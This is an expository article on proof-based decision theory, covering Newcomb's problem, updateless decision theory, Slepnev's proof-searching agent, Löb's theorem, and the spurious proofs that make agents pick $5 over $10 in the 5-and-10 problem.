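# Proof-based decision theory and the missing theory of logical counterfactuals

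## The question in 2009: what could a program do other than what it does?

Proof-based decision theory studies agents that are computer programs and that choose an action by searching for formal proofs of what follows from each available action. It is a small branch of decision theory, the study, in philosophy, economics and statistics, of which option an agent should take given its beliefs and preferences. It began in 2009 and 2010 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, later developed much of it. Most decision theory assumes that an agent has several options and that each would have some outcome. But when the agent is a program, its action is a mathematical fact, like the sum of two numbers, and it is unclear what "would" means for the options the program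 does not take.

The difficulty arises even in the simplest setting. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by the MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2015), considers a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will take exactly one action, but to choose well it has to compare that action with others. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) had described this process in *Possibility and Could-ness*. A decision algorithm cannot just print its only possible output, because that output depends on a comparison it has yet to make. It has to suppose that it returns A and work out the consequences, do the same for B, and then rank the results. All but one of these suppositions are false, and the algorithm cannot determine which one is true until it finishes. On this account, "I could jump off the cliff" means that the person's planning treats jumping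 as an available action, which can be true even if it is physically impossible that the person will ever choose to jump.

That explains why a deterministic agent deliberates, but not how it should get from a false supposition to its consequences. A chess program hardly faces this problem, because the rules of chess define the position after every legal move, including moves the program will never play, and the program is not part of the game it reasons about. A program that is part of the world it reasons about has no such rules. If it supposes a different output, it must also give up another of its beliefs (about its own text, the hardware, or the laws of arithmetic), and its predictions depend on which one it gives up.

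Before a program has worked out which action it will take, every action is still open from its point of view, so it can coherently consider each in turn. This is a common reply to the objection that the program is considering something impossible. But the program also needs a rule for what to hold fixed while it considers an action, and in some well-known problems two reasonable rules lead to opposite choices.

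### A predictor and a copy

The physicist William Newcomb devised the most famous of these problems, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) brought it into philosophy. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices puts two boxes in front of you, and you may take both or only the second. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that you would take only the second box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The being has already made its prediction, and the contents of the boxes are now fixed.

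| | The second box is full | The second box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only the second | $1,000,000 | $0 |

In each column, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, whatever the being did. Yet people who take both almost always find the second box empty, and people who take only the second almost always find the million. This second argument, for taking only the second box, works even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If it is right with probability q, taking only the second box brings 1,000,000q on average and taking both brings 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − q), so the first sum is larger when q exceeds 0.5005. Readers of *Scientific American* disagreed when its columnist Martin Gardner put the problem to them. Nozick sorted the first 148 letters that tried to resolve it for Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of these, 89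 favoured taking only the second box, 37 favoured taking both, and the rest proposed some way of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible.

The other problem replaces the predictor with a copy. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. In the version that matters here both players are the same deterministic program, and each knows it. The payoffs to one player are these:

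| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting gains one point in either column. But two runs of the same program on the same input cannot differ, so either both players get 2 points or both get 1.

The two main schools of decision theory disagree on both problems. Evidential decision theory ranks an action by how well the agent should expect to do on learning that it takes that action. Its followers take only the second box, because that choice nearly always indicates that the box contains a million, and they cooperate with the copy. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, taking the dependence of outcomes on acts "to be causal rather than merely evidential", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed one way to make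 this precise. His method represents the world as a graph of causes and effects, removes the arrows that lead into the agent's action, sets the action directly, and leaves everything that is not downstream of it unchanged. This intervention changes neither the money in the box nor the copy's move, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and defects. In the dilemma, if the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p and defecting yields 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, which is one point more for any p.

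Each school has a good case against the other. Nozick's case against the evidential rule concerns a man who does not know which of two men was his father. One of them died in his thirties of a hereditary disease, and the gene for the disease also gives its carriers a taste for scholarship. The son would rather be a scholar than a baseball player, but becoming a scholar would be evidence that he has the gene, so he takes up baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", which is hard to dispute because the career does not affect the gene. The case against the causal rule is that its followers leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000, an outcome they foresee and still consider rational. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, add that an agent following the causal rule would not always choose to keep following it. Suppose an agent learns that someone is about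 to copy it, and has one chance to rewrite its own code first. Causal reasoning favors becoming a cooperator, because that raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2. If the agent misses the chance, the same reasoning favors defecting a moment later.

Both rules have a further problem when the agent is a program. If the agent has an accurate enough model of itself and its world, it assigns probability zero to every action except the one it takes, and a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein point out that evidential decision theory therefore assigns no value to the alternatives the agent needs to compare. The causal rule does assign them values, but in the copy's case it does so by evaluating an impossible situation, in which one program gives two different outputs on the same input. It also requires a graph in which "the action" is a single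 node, and nobody has said how to find that node in a full description of a computer made of transistors.

None of this requires a perfect copy. Against an opponent that matches the agent's move nine times out of ten, cooperating averages 1.8 points and defecting 1.2, and cooperating does better whenever the rate of matching exceeds three in four. Anyone who can partly predict an agent, such as a programmer who knows its code, can put it in this position.

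### Choosing the output of an algorithm

In August 2009, the cryptographer Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* to change what an agent thinks it is choosing. Dai's agent is an algorithm S that knows its own source code. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and observations, and must return an output. It considers what the consequences would be if S returned Y instead of Z on input X.

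The most direct consequences of S returning Y on input X are computational. Any program that calls S on X will receive Y, and one can trace the difference through the rest of that program's run. Other consequences are logical. If a second algorithm S′ has different code but provably gives the same outputs as S, then choosing an output for S also chooses it for S′ and for every program that calls S′. The physical world is modeled as another program, with S embedded in it. On this view, the copy in the prisoner's dilemma and a predictor that runs the agent's code need no special treatment, because the output of S appears in both. The agent compares a world in which S returns "cooperate" everywhere with a world in which S returns "defect" everywhere, and cooperates because its payoff is 2 in the first and 1 in the second.

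Written out, the agent cares about some list of programs and has a utility function U over the ways in which they might run. For each possible output Y it forms a probability distribution P_Y over combined execution histories E, and it returns the Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(E) · U(E), summed over all E.

The formula uses the observation X only to settle which output the agent is choosing. It doesn't update on X in the usual way, by discarding the possibilities that X rules out. Dai's example is counterfactual mugging, in which the agent starts with $100 and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it keeps its money, while Dai's agent considers both outcomes of the toss. With a reliable predictor, an algorithm that pays ends up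 with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, against $100 for an algorithm that refuses. Because the agent doesn't update on its observations, the theory came to be called updateless decision theory (UDT). In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares published later, the agent also chooses the output of its decision algorithm.

Most of the difficulty is now in P_Y, which is supposed to describe how the world would likely go if S returned Y. For all but one Y, the supposition that S returns Y is mathematically false. Dai used a "mathematical intuition subroutine" as a placeholder for computing P_Y and listed reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. A year later, Vladimir Slepnev described the first agent that uses formal proofs for this purpose. A few facts of logic determine what such proofs can establish.

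### Implication, proof and Löb's theorem

In mathematics, "if A then B", written A → B, is a material implication. Graham Priest (2021), in *Inference*, gives its standard reading as "not-A or B". It is false only when A is true and B is false, so any implication with a false first half is true. "If 2 + 2 = 5, the Moon is larger than the Sun" and "if 2 + 2 = 5, the Moon is smaller than the Sun" are both true. This convention does no harm in proving theorems, because you can use A → B to reach B only if you already have A.

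Under the closely related principle of explosion, a contradiction implies everything. If P and not-P both hold, then "P or Q" follows from P for any Q, and not-P rules out P, which leaves Q. So a formal system that proves not-A also proves A → B for every B, since assuming A then gives a contradiction.

The formal system in this literature is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. They cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. PA can also be used to reason about agents that are programs, because programs can be coded as numbers with the technique Kurt Gödel used in 1931 for formulas and proofs. "Program A returns 1" then becomes a statement about numbers. If a program halts, PA proves what it returns, since a record of the computation can be turned line by line into a proof. PA also disproves every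 claim that the program returns something else.

"There is a proof of P in PA" is a statement about numbers too, and its usual abbreviation is □P. With "PA ⊢ P" for "PA proves P", three facts about the operator □ carry nearly all the arguments in this field:

1. If PA ⊢ P, then PA ⊢ □P.
2. PA ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
3. PA ⊢ □P → □□P.

According to the first, if PA proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. The second lets one chain proofs inside the box, and the third is the first stated as a theorem of PA.

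A formal system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, written ⊥, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system is consistent, because contradictions are not true, but a consistent system can be unsound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem lets us construct an example. It states that a consistent system with enough arithmetic, such as PA, cannot prove its own consistency. PA therefore has no proof of ¬□⊥, the statement that no proof of a contradiction exists. This means that adding the opposite statement, □⊥, to PA as an axiom gives a system that is consistent but unsound, because □⊥ is false.

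Soundness means that whenever P is provable, P is true. So every statement of the form □P → P is true of PA. One might expect PA to prove them all. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it proves hardly any of the interesting ones:

**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

The proof uses another of Gödel's tools, the diagonal lemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives much the same proof. For any property that arithmetic can express, the lemma provides a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has the property. Suppose that PA ⊢ □P → P.

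1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence L with PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → P).
2. The left-to-right half of step 1 is a theorem, so it is provably provable, and distributing the box gives PA ⊢ □L → □(□L → P).
3. Distributing the box once more gives PA ⊢ □L → (□□L → □P).
4. By the third fact above, PA ⊢ □L → □□L.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give PA ⊢ □L → □P.
6. With the supposition □P → P, this becomes PA ⊢ □L → P.
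7. By step 1 the statement □L → P is equivalent to L, so PA ⊢ L.
8. By the first fact, PA ⊢ □L.
9. Steps 6 and 8 give PA ⊢ P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is ⊥. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA, so Löb's theorem implies that if PA proves its own consistency, PA proves a contradiction.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" only where it can prove P itself, so PA has no general theorem that its proofs are trustworthy. An agent could be a program that searches through all proofs in PA and returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1. Let P be the statement that this program returns 1. From the program's text, PA can prove that if a proof of P exists, the program does return 1, which is □P → P. By Löb's theorem PA then proves P, so the search finds a proof and the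 program returns 1. The same construction works for any other number, or for an action that the programmer would regret.

### Why an implication will not do as a "would"

Dai's P_Y requires a logical counterfactual, a statement of what would be true if a logical or mathematical fact, such as the output of a program, were different. Philosophers call such a statement a counterpossible or counterlogical, and they dispute whether it can ever be more than trivially true. Some examples seem to make sense. Soares and Fallenstein mention the claim that the internet's cryptography would fail if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve. This claim would still look right even if a proof that P differs from NP showed the supposition to be impossible.

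Newcomb himself came close to this question with a variant of the two boxes that Nozick reports in Gardner's column. The predictor writes down a whole number, and the player gets the million only if that number is prime. This seems to require the player's choice to make a number prime. Nozick answers, on behalf of those who believe in backward causation, that the choice would affect which number the predictor wrote, not the properties of numbers. That answer doesn't work when the player is a program and the predictor computes its output, because what the program returns on a given input is the same kind of fact as whether a number is prime.

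Material implication is the obvious candidate for a logical counterfactual, because it is precise and PA can prove implications about programs. Soares and Fallenstein show why it fails with a very small program, A(), which has three possible actions, High, Med and Low. Its world, E(), returns payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 for them respectively. A() consists only of an instruction to return Low. The right counterfactual is that Med would have given a payoff of 2, and PA does prove A() = Med → E() = 2. But PA also proves that A() does not return Med, so by explosion it proves A() = Med → E() = 3 and A() = Med → E() = 1 as well. Someone who looks for the best action by searching for one that provably implies a payoff of 3, and who tries Med before High, will find a valid proof and wrongly recommend Med.

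The prisoner's dilemma against a copy shows why the idea was still worth pursuing. The world runs the same program twice and looks up the payoff, so a reasoner can prove A() = C → E() = 2, where C stands for cooperating, by substituting C for both runs and reading 2 off the table. This proof depends on how the world is built and doesn't require knowing what A() returns. But if the reasoner can also prove that A() defects, then A() = C → E() = 0 is a theorem too, because both statements are material implications, which hold whenever the antecedent is false. Implications can therefore guide an agent only while it has no proof of what it will not do, and PA proves the output of every program that halts.

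## 2010: An agent that acts on what it can prove

A proof of what a program returns can be extremely long. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Vladimir Slepnev, 2010) described an agent that considers only proofs up to a fixed length. Any proof that the agent will not take a given action is too long for it to find.

Slepnev's setting contains two deterministic programs. The world program U() takes no inputs, calls the agent A() somewhere in its text, and returns a number, the utility. The agent has the source code of both programs, including its own. (A program can contain a full description of itself by a standard trick called quining.) The task is to write a single A() that makes U() return as much as possible, for many different world programs and without knowing in advance which one it will face. Slepnev's proposal, in outline, is this:

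```
A():
    go through every proof in PA of length at most N
    if a proof ends in "A() = a → U() = u", list the pair (a, u)
    return the a from the listed pair with the largest u
```

The search always finishes, because there are only finitely many proofs of length N or less. A() examines proofs about U() but never runs it, so the search finishes even in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. One reader had worried that the two programs would call each other forever in that case. Slepnev suggested returning a random action or zero if the list is empty at the end.

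### Newcomb's problem as a program

Let 1 stand for taking only the second box and 2 for taking both. Newcomb's problem then becomes a world program of three lines:

```
U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if A() = 2, otherwise 1000000
    return box1 + box2 if A() = 2, otherwise box2
```

The second line is the predictor, which fills the box according to what the agent returns. The third line is the choice itself.

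Suppose that A() = 1. Since 1 is not 2, the second line puts 1,000,000 in the second box, and the third line returns the contents of that box alone. This proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000. Suppose instead that A() = 2. The second line leaves the second box empty, and the third line returns 1,000 + 0, which proves A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. Both proofs are short because they only substitute a value for the calls to A() and don't use its code. The agent lists (1, 1,000,000) and (2, 1,000), returns 1, and gets 1,000,000.

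The same search leads the agent to cooperate with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. In *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev had already written a program that cooperates with a similar one, but Slepnev had specified in advance that it should cooperate if it found a proof that both players return the same output. The new agent has no such instruction and only compares utilities.

### Why the false suppositions do no harm

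The list doesn't also contain (2, 5,000,000), which would lead the agent to take both boxes, even though one of the agent's two implications has a false antecedent. Slepnev called the reason "very weird".

The agent chooses the pair (a, u) with the largest utility and returns a. Because A() halts, PA proves A() = a. PA also proves A() = a → U() = u, so it proves U() = u. U() halts too, so PA proves the value U() actually returns. If PA is consistent, that value must be u, so the chosen pair is always accurate. This holds because the agent makes the antecedent, A() = a, true by returning a.

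This settles Newcomb's problem. The list contains (1, 1,000,000), so the winning utility is at least 1,000,000, and U() returns the winning utility. If the agent took both boxes, U() would return only 1,000, so the agent must take one box.

A similar argument shows why the agent cannot rule out either action during its search. Suppose it found a proof of A() ≠ 2. By the principle of explosion, a few more lines would prove A() = 2 → U() = 10,000,000, or the same for any other sum. If those lines fit within the limit, the agent would take action 2, and PA would prove both A() ≠ 2 and A() = 2. So if PA is consistent, it has no proof of A() ≠ 2 short enough to leave room for the extra lines.

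Two different utilities for the same action would cause the same trouble. If the agent proved that taking both boxes yields 1,000 and also that it yields 2,000, it could combine the two proofs to prove that it does not take both boxes. A commenter on Slepnev's post used this point to spell out the full argument. So as far as the agent can tell, each action has a single outcome, even though all but one of these outcomes are impossible.

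The argument requires the limit N to be large enough to include, for each action, the straightforward proof that follows the text of U(). If the proof for the best action is too long, the agent may never consider that action. The argument also doesn't exclude a misleading proof whose length is just under N, because the extra lines would no longer fit. But such a proof can't change the decision, because if the agent chooses its pair, the pair is accurate, and if the agent doesn't, the straightforward pair for the same action is still on the list. Agents that stop at the first suitable proof don't have this protection.

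The argument also assumes that PA is consistent, which is why the agent can't use it. One reader asked why the agent couldn't find the two proofs, notice that action 1 has higher utility, conclude that A() ≠ 2, and so derive a contradiction. That conclusion requires knowing that no other proof assigns action 2 a higher utility. This follows if PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove its own consistency. PA can still prove A() ≠ 2 with a proof that records the agent's entire run, including every candidate proof it checks. With an alphabet of 20 symbols there are 20^N strings of length N, so that proof is far longer than any the agent considers.

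Another commenter tried to replace the search with an axiom saying that the agent maximizes utility: if A() = a implies a higher utility than A() = b does, then A() ≠ b. In Newcomb's problem the axiom gives A() ≠ 2, as it should. But then A() = 2 → U() = 1,000,000,000 is also true, because its antecedent is false, so the axiom gives A() ≠ 1 as well and leaves the agent with no action. Slepnev's rule avoids this because it uses only the implications that the search proves, not all true ones.

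Another condition is that the world program's result may depend on what A() returns, but not on how A() works. As Slepnev acknowledged in the comments, a world program that inspects the agent's source code or measures its running time can single out any particular agent and penalize it, so no agent could do well in all such worlds. Newcomb's problem meets the condition because the predictor responds only to the choice.

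A programmer could write this agent in any ordinary language, but nobody could usefully run it. Even for the three-line program above, there are far too many candidate proofs to search, and Slepnev agreed that the method is "completely impractical". The aim was correctness rather than efficiency. In a later set of slides, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev asks which decision is correct regardless of how much computation the reasoning takes.

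### Control without a control variable

In an ordinary control problem, the outcome depends on a variable, such as the setting of a valve, and the task is to find its best value. U() has no such variable, and its code completely determines its output, so it is puzzling how an agent could control it. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, took up this puzzle in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). He called the agent's influence "ambient control", and Slepnev credited this idea as the basis for his own algorithm.

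Replacing each call to A() with the agent's full code leaves nothing in the text of U() that marks where the agent is, so the calls cannot serve as the missing variable. In Nesov's example, a version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs a different program, A2(), which always returns the same output as A() but need not resemble it in any other way. Only the last line of U() now calls A() by name.

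One of Slepnev's readers had proposed a simpler method that needs no proofs. Since the agent has the code of U(), it could replace A() with 1, run the result, do the same with 2, and keep the better action. Slepnev admitted that his algorithm adds little when every call to the agent is explicit. But the simpler method fails in Nesov's version, because the replacement changes only the last line and leaves the call to A2() as it was. The method therefore makes the same mistake as causal decision theory, treating the contents of the second box as fixed when it compares the two actions. Taking both boxes always comes out $1,000 ahead, so the agent would take both and find the second box empty, since A2() returns the same answer.

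The proof search does better if it can find a proof that A2() = A(). Then A() = 1 implies that A2() = 1, so the second box is full and U() = 1,000,000, while A() = 2 implies that the box is empty and U() = 1,000. These are the same two implications as before, but the agent finds them without being told that A2() is relevant. However, the proof that the two programs agree must fit within the limit, and it may not if someone has thoroughly disguised the copy.

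Nesov went further and argued that stating the dependence explicitly can be harmful. If the world program receives the agent's action as an input while the predictor still runs A2(), the problem is the same, but it becomes tempting to treat the input as the only thing the agent controls. He recommended putting the agent's code back into the world program, forgetting where it was placed, and leaving the agent to work out every dependence.

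Soares and Fallenstein regard this as a major advantage over drawing a graph of the agent's influence. Whoever draws the graph must first find every copy of the agent's algorithm, including copies in other programming languages, and decide how to represent programs that only partly match it. A proof search handles both tasks through the proofs it finds. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the method with a blackmail case involving an agent closely related to Slepnev's. A researcher has the agent's source code and a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher runs the code to predict what the agent will do, and releases the virus only if the prediction is that it will pay. The agent can prove that it would lose $100 million by paying and nothing by refusing, so it refuses, and therefore never receives a demand. Its decision affects the outcome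 only through the researcher's prediction, which is why Nesov says that the agent may exert control from anywhere.

Nesov's answer to the puzzle of control is that an agent can make statements about its own decision true, although it usually cannot prove them beforehand. When it makes A() = 1 true, it also makes true whatever follows from A() = 1, including the value of U(). The agent can compare its options using these implications about the actual program, so nobody has to specify a second world in which it takes both boxes or say how much that world is worth.

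This works only for the agent's own actions. Slepnev warned that an agent that reasoned about another program this way would "fail miserably". Nothing prevents it from proving what the other program returns, and once it has, it can prove anything about what would follow if that program returned something else.

### What the comments called into question

The argument for the algorithm establishes much less about the actions the agent rejects than about the one it takes. Suppose the search yields A() = 1 → U() = 5 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. Then the agent returns 2 and the world program returns 1,000. One of the first commenters pointed out that this result does not show that U() would have been 5 if the agent had returned 1. Outside the algorithm, that claim has no clear meaning beyond the fact that the search found a certain theorem.

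The commenter didn't expect this to lead to bad choices, which seems right for the exhaustive search if the limit is generous. But once the agent has returned 2, the implication from A() = 1 to U() = 7 is as true as the one to U() = 5. The only reason to prefer 5 is that its implication has a proof within the limit. So Slepnev's algorithm gives a usable substitute for "would", but doesn't explain what makes one claim about an untaken action right and another wrong.

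This matters for anyone who wants to approximate the ideal agent. In the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, a route's length doesn't depend on how one finds it, so it is easy to check how close a quick method comes to the best answer. A reader objected that the value of an action in Slepnev's setup seems to exist only inside the algorithm that is choosing. Slepnev replied that people outside the system can see where the agent ends and the world begins, and can compare what U() returns with different agents in it. This comparison ranks agents, but it doesn't assign a value to an action that a given agent doesn't take.

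A more practical worry is that the agent needs an exact utility for each action. If U() depends on facts the agent can't settle, the list may be empty. One commenter suggested adding an assumption X and searching for proofs that X and A() = a together imply U() = u. The agent would then average the utilities it found for each action, giving more weight to those with shorter assumptions. But Slepnev pointed out that X can be a false statement such as 0 = 1, which is very short and implies any utility.

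The other obvious remedy is to replace proofs with probabilities, as Dai had planned to do with his mathematical intuition subroutine. A module would estimate how likely each action is to imply each possible utility, and the agent would choose the action with the highest expected utility. The commenter who had questioned the meaning of the untaken action had once thought it might work to judge such modules by their accuracy and reject any that give high probability to false statements, but then gave a counterexample.

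In the example, U() returns 1,000 if A() = 1 and 5 otherwise. The module assigns 99% probability to A() = 1 → U() = 1 and 99% to A() = 2 → U() = 5. If it puts the remaining 1% on small utilities, action 2 looks better, so the agent returns 2 and gets 5 when it could have had 1,000. Both statements are true. The second describes what happened, and the first is true because A() = 1 is false. A test that penalizes only false statements would therefore give this module an excellent score. Slepnev concluded that such a module could be "100% truthful and evil at the same time".

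This can go wrong even if the module isn't malicious. Once the agent returns 2, the statement A() = 1 → U() = u is true for every u. A module that gave high probability to all true statements would therefore have to give high probability to every possible utility of action 1, and those numbers could not form a probability distribution. The exhaustive proof search avoids the problem because the text of U() provides a short proof of A() = 1 → U() = 1,000, so that pair goes on the list whatever the agent does. A replacement for the proofs would have to favor the same implication over equally true ones, and accuracy alone would not ensure that it did.

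## 2011 to 2012: How a valid proof can make the agent choose the worse action

Slepnev's 2010 agent looks through every proof up to its length limit before it chooses. An agent that stops at the first suitable proof can go badly wrong, even if that proof is valid. The standard example is the 5-and-10 problem. The agent can take $5 or $10, it wants as much money as possible, and nothing else depends on its choice:

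```
U():
    if A() = 5, return 5
    if A() = 10, return 10
```

Two implications follow directly from this text: A() = 5 → U() = 5 and A() = 10 → U() = 10. An agent that compares them takes the $10. But suppose the agent first finds a proof of A() = 10 → U() = 0 and looks no further. It then compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. This choice makes A() = 10 false, so the implication the agent acted on is vacuously true, meaning true only because its antecedent is false.

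A spurious proof is a valid proof of "if I do a, the utility is u" when that statement is true only because the agent does not do a. In this example, PA proves that taking the $10 yields 10, so it can prove that taking the $10 yields 0 only if it can also prove that the agent won't take the $10. The puzzle is how the agent could find such a proof before it has decided anything.

Informal versions of the problem are older than proof-based agents. The AI researcher Gary Drescher gave one in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). An agent has an action A7 worth 7 and an action A6 worth 6. It evaluates A7 correctly, then considers A6. It knows that it maximizes utility and that an action worth 7 is available, so it infers that if it chose A6, A6 would have to be worth at least 7. This contradicts the value it already had for A6, so it has to set aside one of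 the facts it knows. If it sets aside the fact that it maximizes utility, A6 is still worth 6, but if it sets aside the value of A6, it wrongly concludes that A6 would be worth at least 7. Drescher later described the example as a simple illustration of the need to specify what a counterfactual holds fixed. LessWrong's wiki entry *5-and-10* gives a version with money, in which a money-optimizer supposes that it takes $5 and concludes that $5 must be more than $10.

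These versions show that an agent could reason badly, but not that any particular program would. That takes Löb's theorem.

### The derivation

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, sets out the argument line by line. The agent in question searches for a proof that assigns a utility to each action. Once it has one utility for every action, it stops and takes the action with the highest. With small changes of notation, the derivation runs as follows:

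1. PA ⊢ A() = 5 → U() = 5, from the text of U().
2. PA ⊢ □(A() = 5 → U() = 5), because PA proves that its theorems are provable.
3. (∗) PA ⊢ the agent finds the proof of A() = 5 → U() = 5.
4. PA ⊢ □(A() = 5) → □(A() ≠ 10), because the agent returns only one action.
5. PA ⊢ □(A() = 5) → □(A() = 10 → U() = 0), because a false antecedent implies anything.
6. (∗) PA ⊢ □(A() = 5) → the agent finds the proof of A() = 10 → U() = 0.
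7. PA ⊢ □(A() = 5) → A() = 5, because an agent that has found the utilities 5 and 0 takes the $5.
8. PA ⊢ A() = 5, by Löb's theorem.

Steps 4 to 7 show only what follows if there is a proof that the agent will take the $5, and Löb's theorem then implies that there is such a proof. Since PA is sound, the agent does take the $5, even though no step assumes that it will.

The two steps marked with a star go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds this proof and uses it". Step 6, for example, holds only if the agent would reach a proof that the $10 yields 0 before any proof that it yields something else. PA must also be able to prove this from the agent's code, and for many searches it can't. Benson-Tilsen points out that the starred steps cannot always be available. If they were, the same argument with the two actions exchanged would prove A() = 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

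They are available for some ordinary-looking agents. Suppose the agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell it whether a given statement has a proof. For each action, the agent goes through possible utilities one at a time, asks whether there is a proof that the action yields that utility, and records the first one that gets a yes. For the $5 it starts with 5, and for the $10 it starts with 0 and then tries 10. Step 3 holds because the first question about the $5 gets a yes. Step 6 holds because, if a proof that the $10 yields 0 exists, the agent records 0 and never asks about 10. All of this can be proved in PA from the agent's code, so the derivation is valid and the agent takes the $5. If the agent asked about 10 before 0, a change that a programmer might have considered a detail, it would record the correct utility and take the $10.

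The argument fails at step 7 for the 2010 agent, which searches exhaustively. Its list might contain the pair (10, 0), but it also contains (10, 10), and the agent picks the action with the largest utility on the list. If there were a short enough proof that the agent takes the $5, the agent could also prove any utility at all for the $10, and it would take the $10 instead. Without step 7, Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Benson-Tilsen's account of the problem attributes to Slepnev an agent that uses only one utility per action, and that agent lacks this protection.

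Slepnev still had a reason to look for an alternative to the exhaustive search. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, from December 2011, Slepnev called the limit on proof length "a magic constant" because nothing in the world program determines it. But without a limit there is always another proof to check, so the agent needs some other rule for stopping, and it may stop at a "silly" implication before it reaches the "serious" one. Slepnev considered it a bigger problem that nobody could say exactly how the two differ.

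### A searcher that accepts only one proof

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs are a problem for updateless decision theory (UDT). Nesov and another LessWrong contributor, orthonormal, asked for a formal version, and Slepnev supplied one in March 2012 in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*.

The agent in this example doesn't look for proofs itself. It receives a proof P as input and checks it. If P is a valid proof that some action is best, the agent takes that action, and otherwise it decides in some other way. Slepnev's first attempt to write this down failed, because P would have to contain a statement about A(P), and so would have to be longer than itself. The solution was to add a program Q() that generates the proof. The proof can then refer to itself through the code of Q(), which may be much shorter than the proof. The programs are these:

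```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof, for some a and u, that
        A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u,
    then return a
    otherwise, decide in some other way
```

The agent's condition means that action a yields u and every other action yields at most u. A well-behaved searcher could easily satisfy it with action 2 and a utility of 10, because the text of U() shows that action 2 yields 10 and that U() never returns more.

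Slepnev's Q() searches for something else. Let X be this statement:

A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5.

Q() goes through possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, which it returns. X and Q() refer to each other, which quining makes possible. X looks false, since U() returns 10 if the agent doesn't return 1.

But suppose that X has a proof. Q() tries every proof in turn, so it eventually reaches a proof of X and returns it. A checks that the proof is valid and has the required form, with a = 1 and u = 5, and returns 1. U() then returns 5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is also true, because its antecedent, A(Q()) ≠ 1, is false. So if X is provable, X is true.

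This argument only traces the steps of three short programs, so PA can formalize it. That gives PA ⊢ □X → X, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ X. Q() therefore does find a proof of X, the agent returns 1, and it gets 5 when it could have had 10.

The argument avoids the difficulty with the starred steps because Q() stops only for a proof of X. If a proof of X exists, Q() will find it, even if other proofs come earlier. The proof that action 2 is best also exists, but Q() ignores it.

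The same reasoning would make the agent choose any other action if that action and its payoff replaced 1 and 5. Whoever writes the searcher can therefore make this agent choose any action, using only valid proofs. Slepnev concluded that an updateless agent can't rely on just any "mathematical intuition module" that guarantees valid arguments.

X is provable and still misleads the agent, so limiting the truthful but misleading probability module to provable statements would not make it safe. That repair might have seemed promising because Slepnev, in the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, had traced the module's failure to the difference between true and provable statements.

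### The same failure by accident

Q() is a contrived example, but Slepnev warned that a programmer could build a badly behaved searcher by accident. Suppose U() runs a long and complicated computation before it returns 10. Any straightforward proof that action 2 is best must follow this computation to the end, which makes the proof much longer. The spurious proof stays about as short as before, because it only concerns the branch in which the agent returns 1.

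Suppose the designer tries to save time by having the searcher start with the actions that are likely to have shorter proofs. The searcher begins with action 1 and looks for a proof that it is best. This part of the search does the same thing as Q(), so it may find the same proof.

Slepnev also described a variation in which the long computation returns 0 instead of 10. Action 1 is then the better choice, but the agent may take it because of the spurious proof, so a tester who looked only at the agent's choices would find nothing wrong.

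Some agents avoid the trap because they never evaluate an action that they don't take. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, gives the example of an agent that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had designed, which takes an action only after proving that if it does so, a fixed goal will be achieved. Taking the action makes the "if" part true, so in a sound system the goal is achieved. The same reasoning applies to an agent that accepts any utility of at least 7. It would take the $5 only after proving that if it does so, it gets at least 7. Taking the $5 would make that implication false, and a sound system can't prove a false statement.

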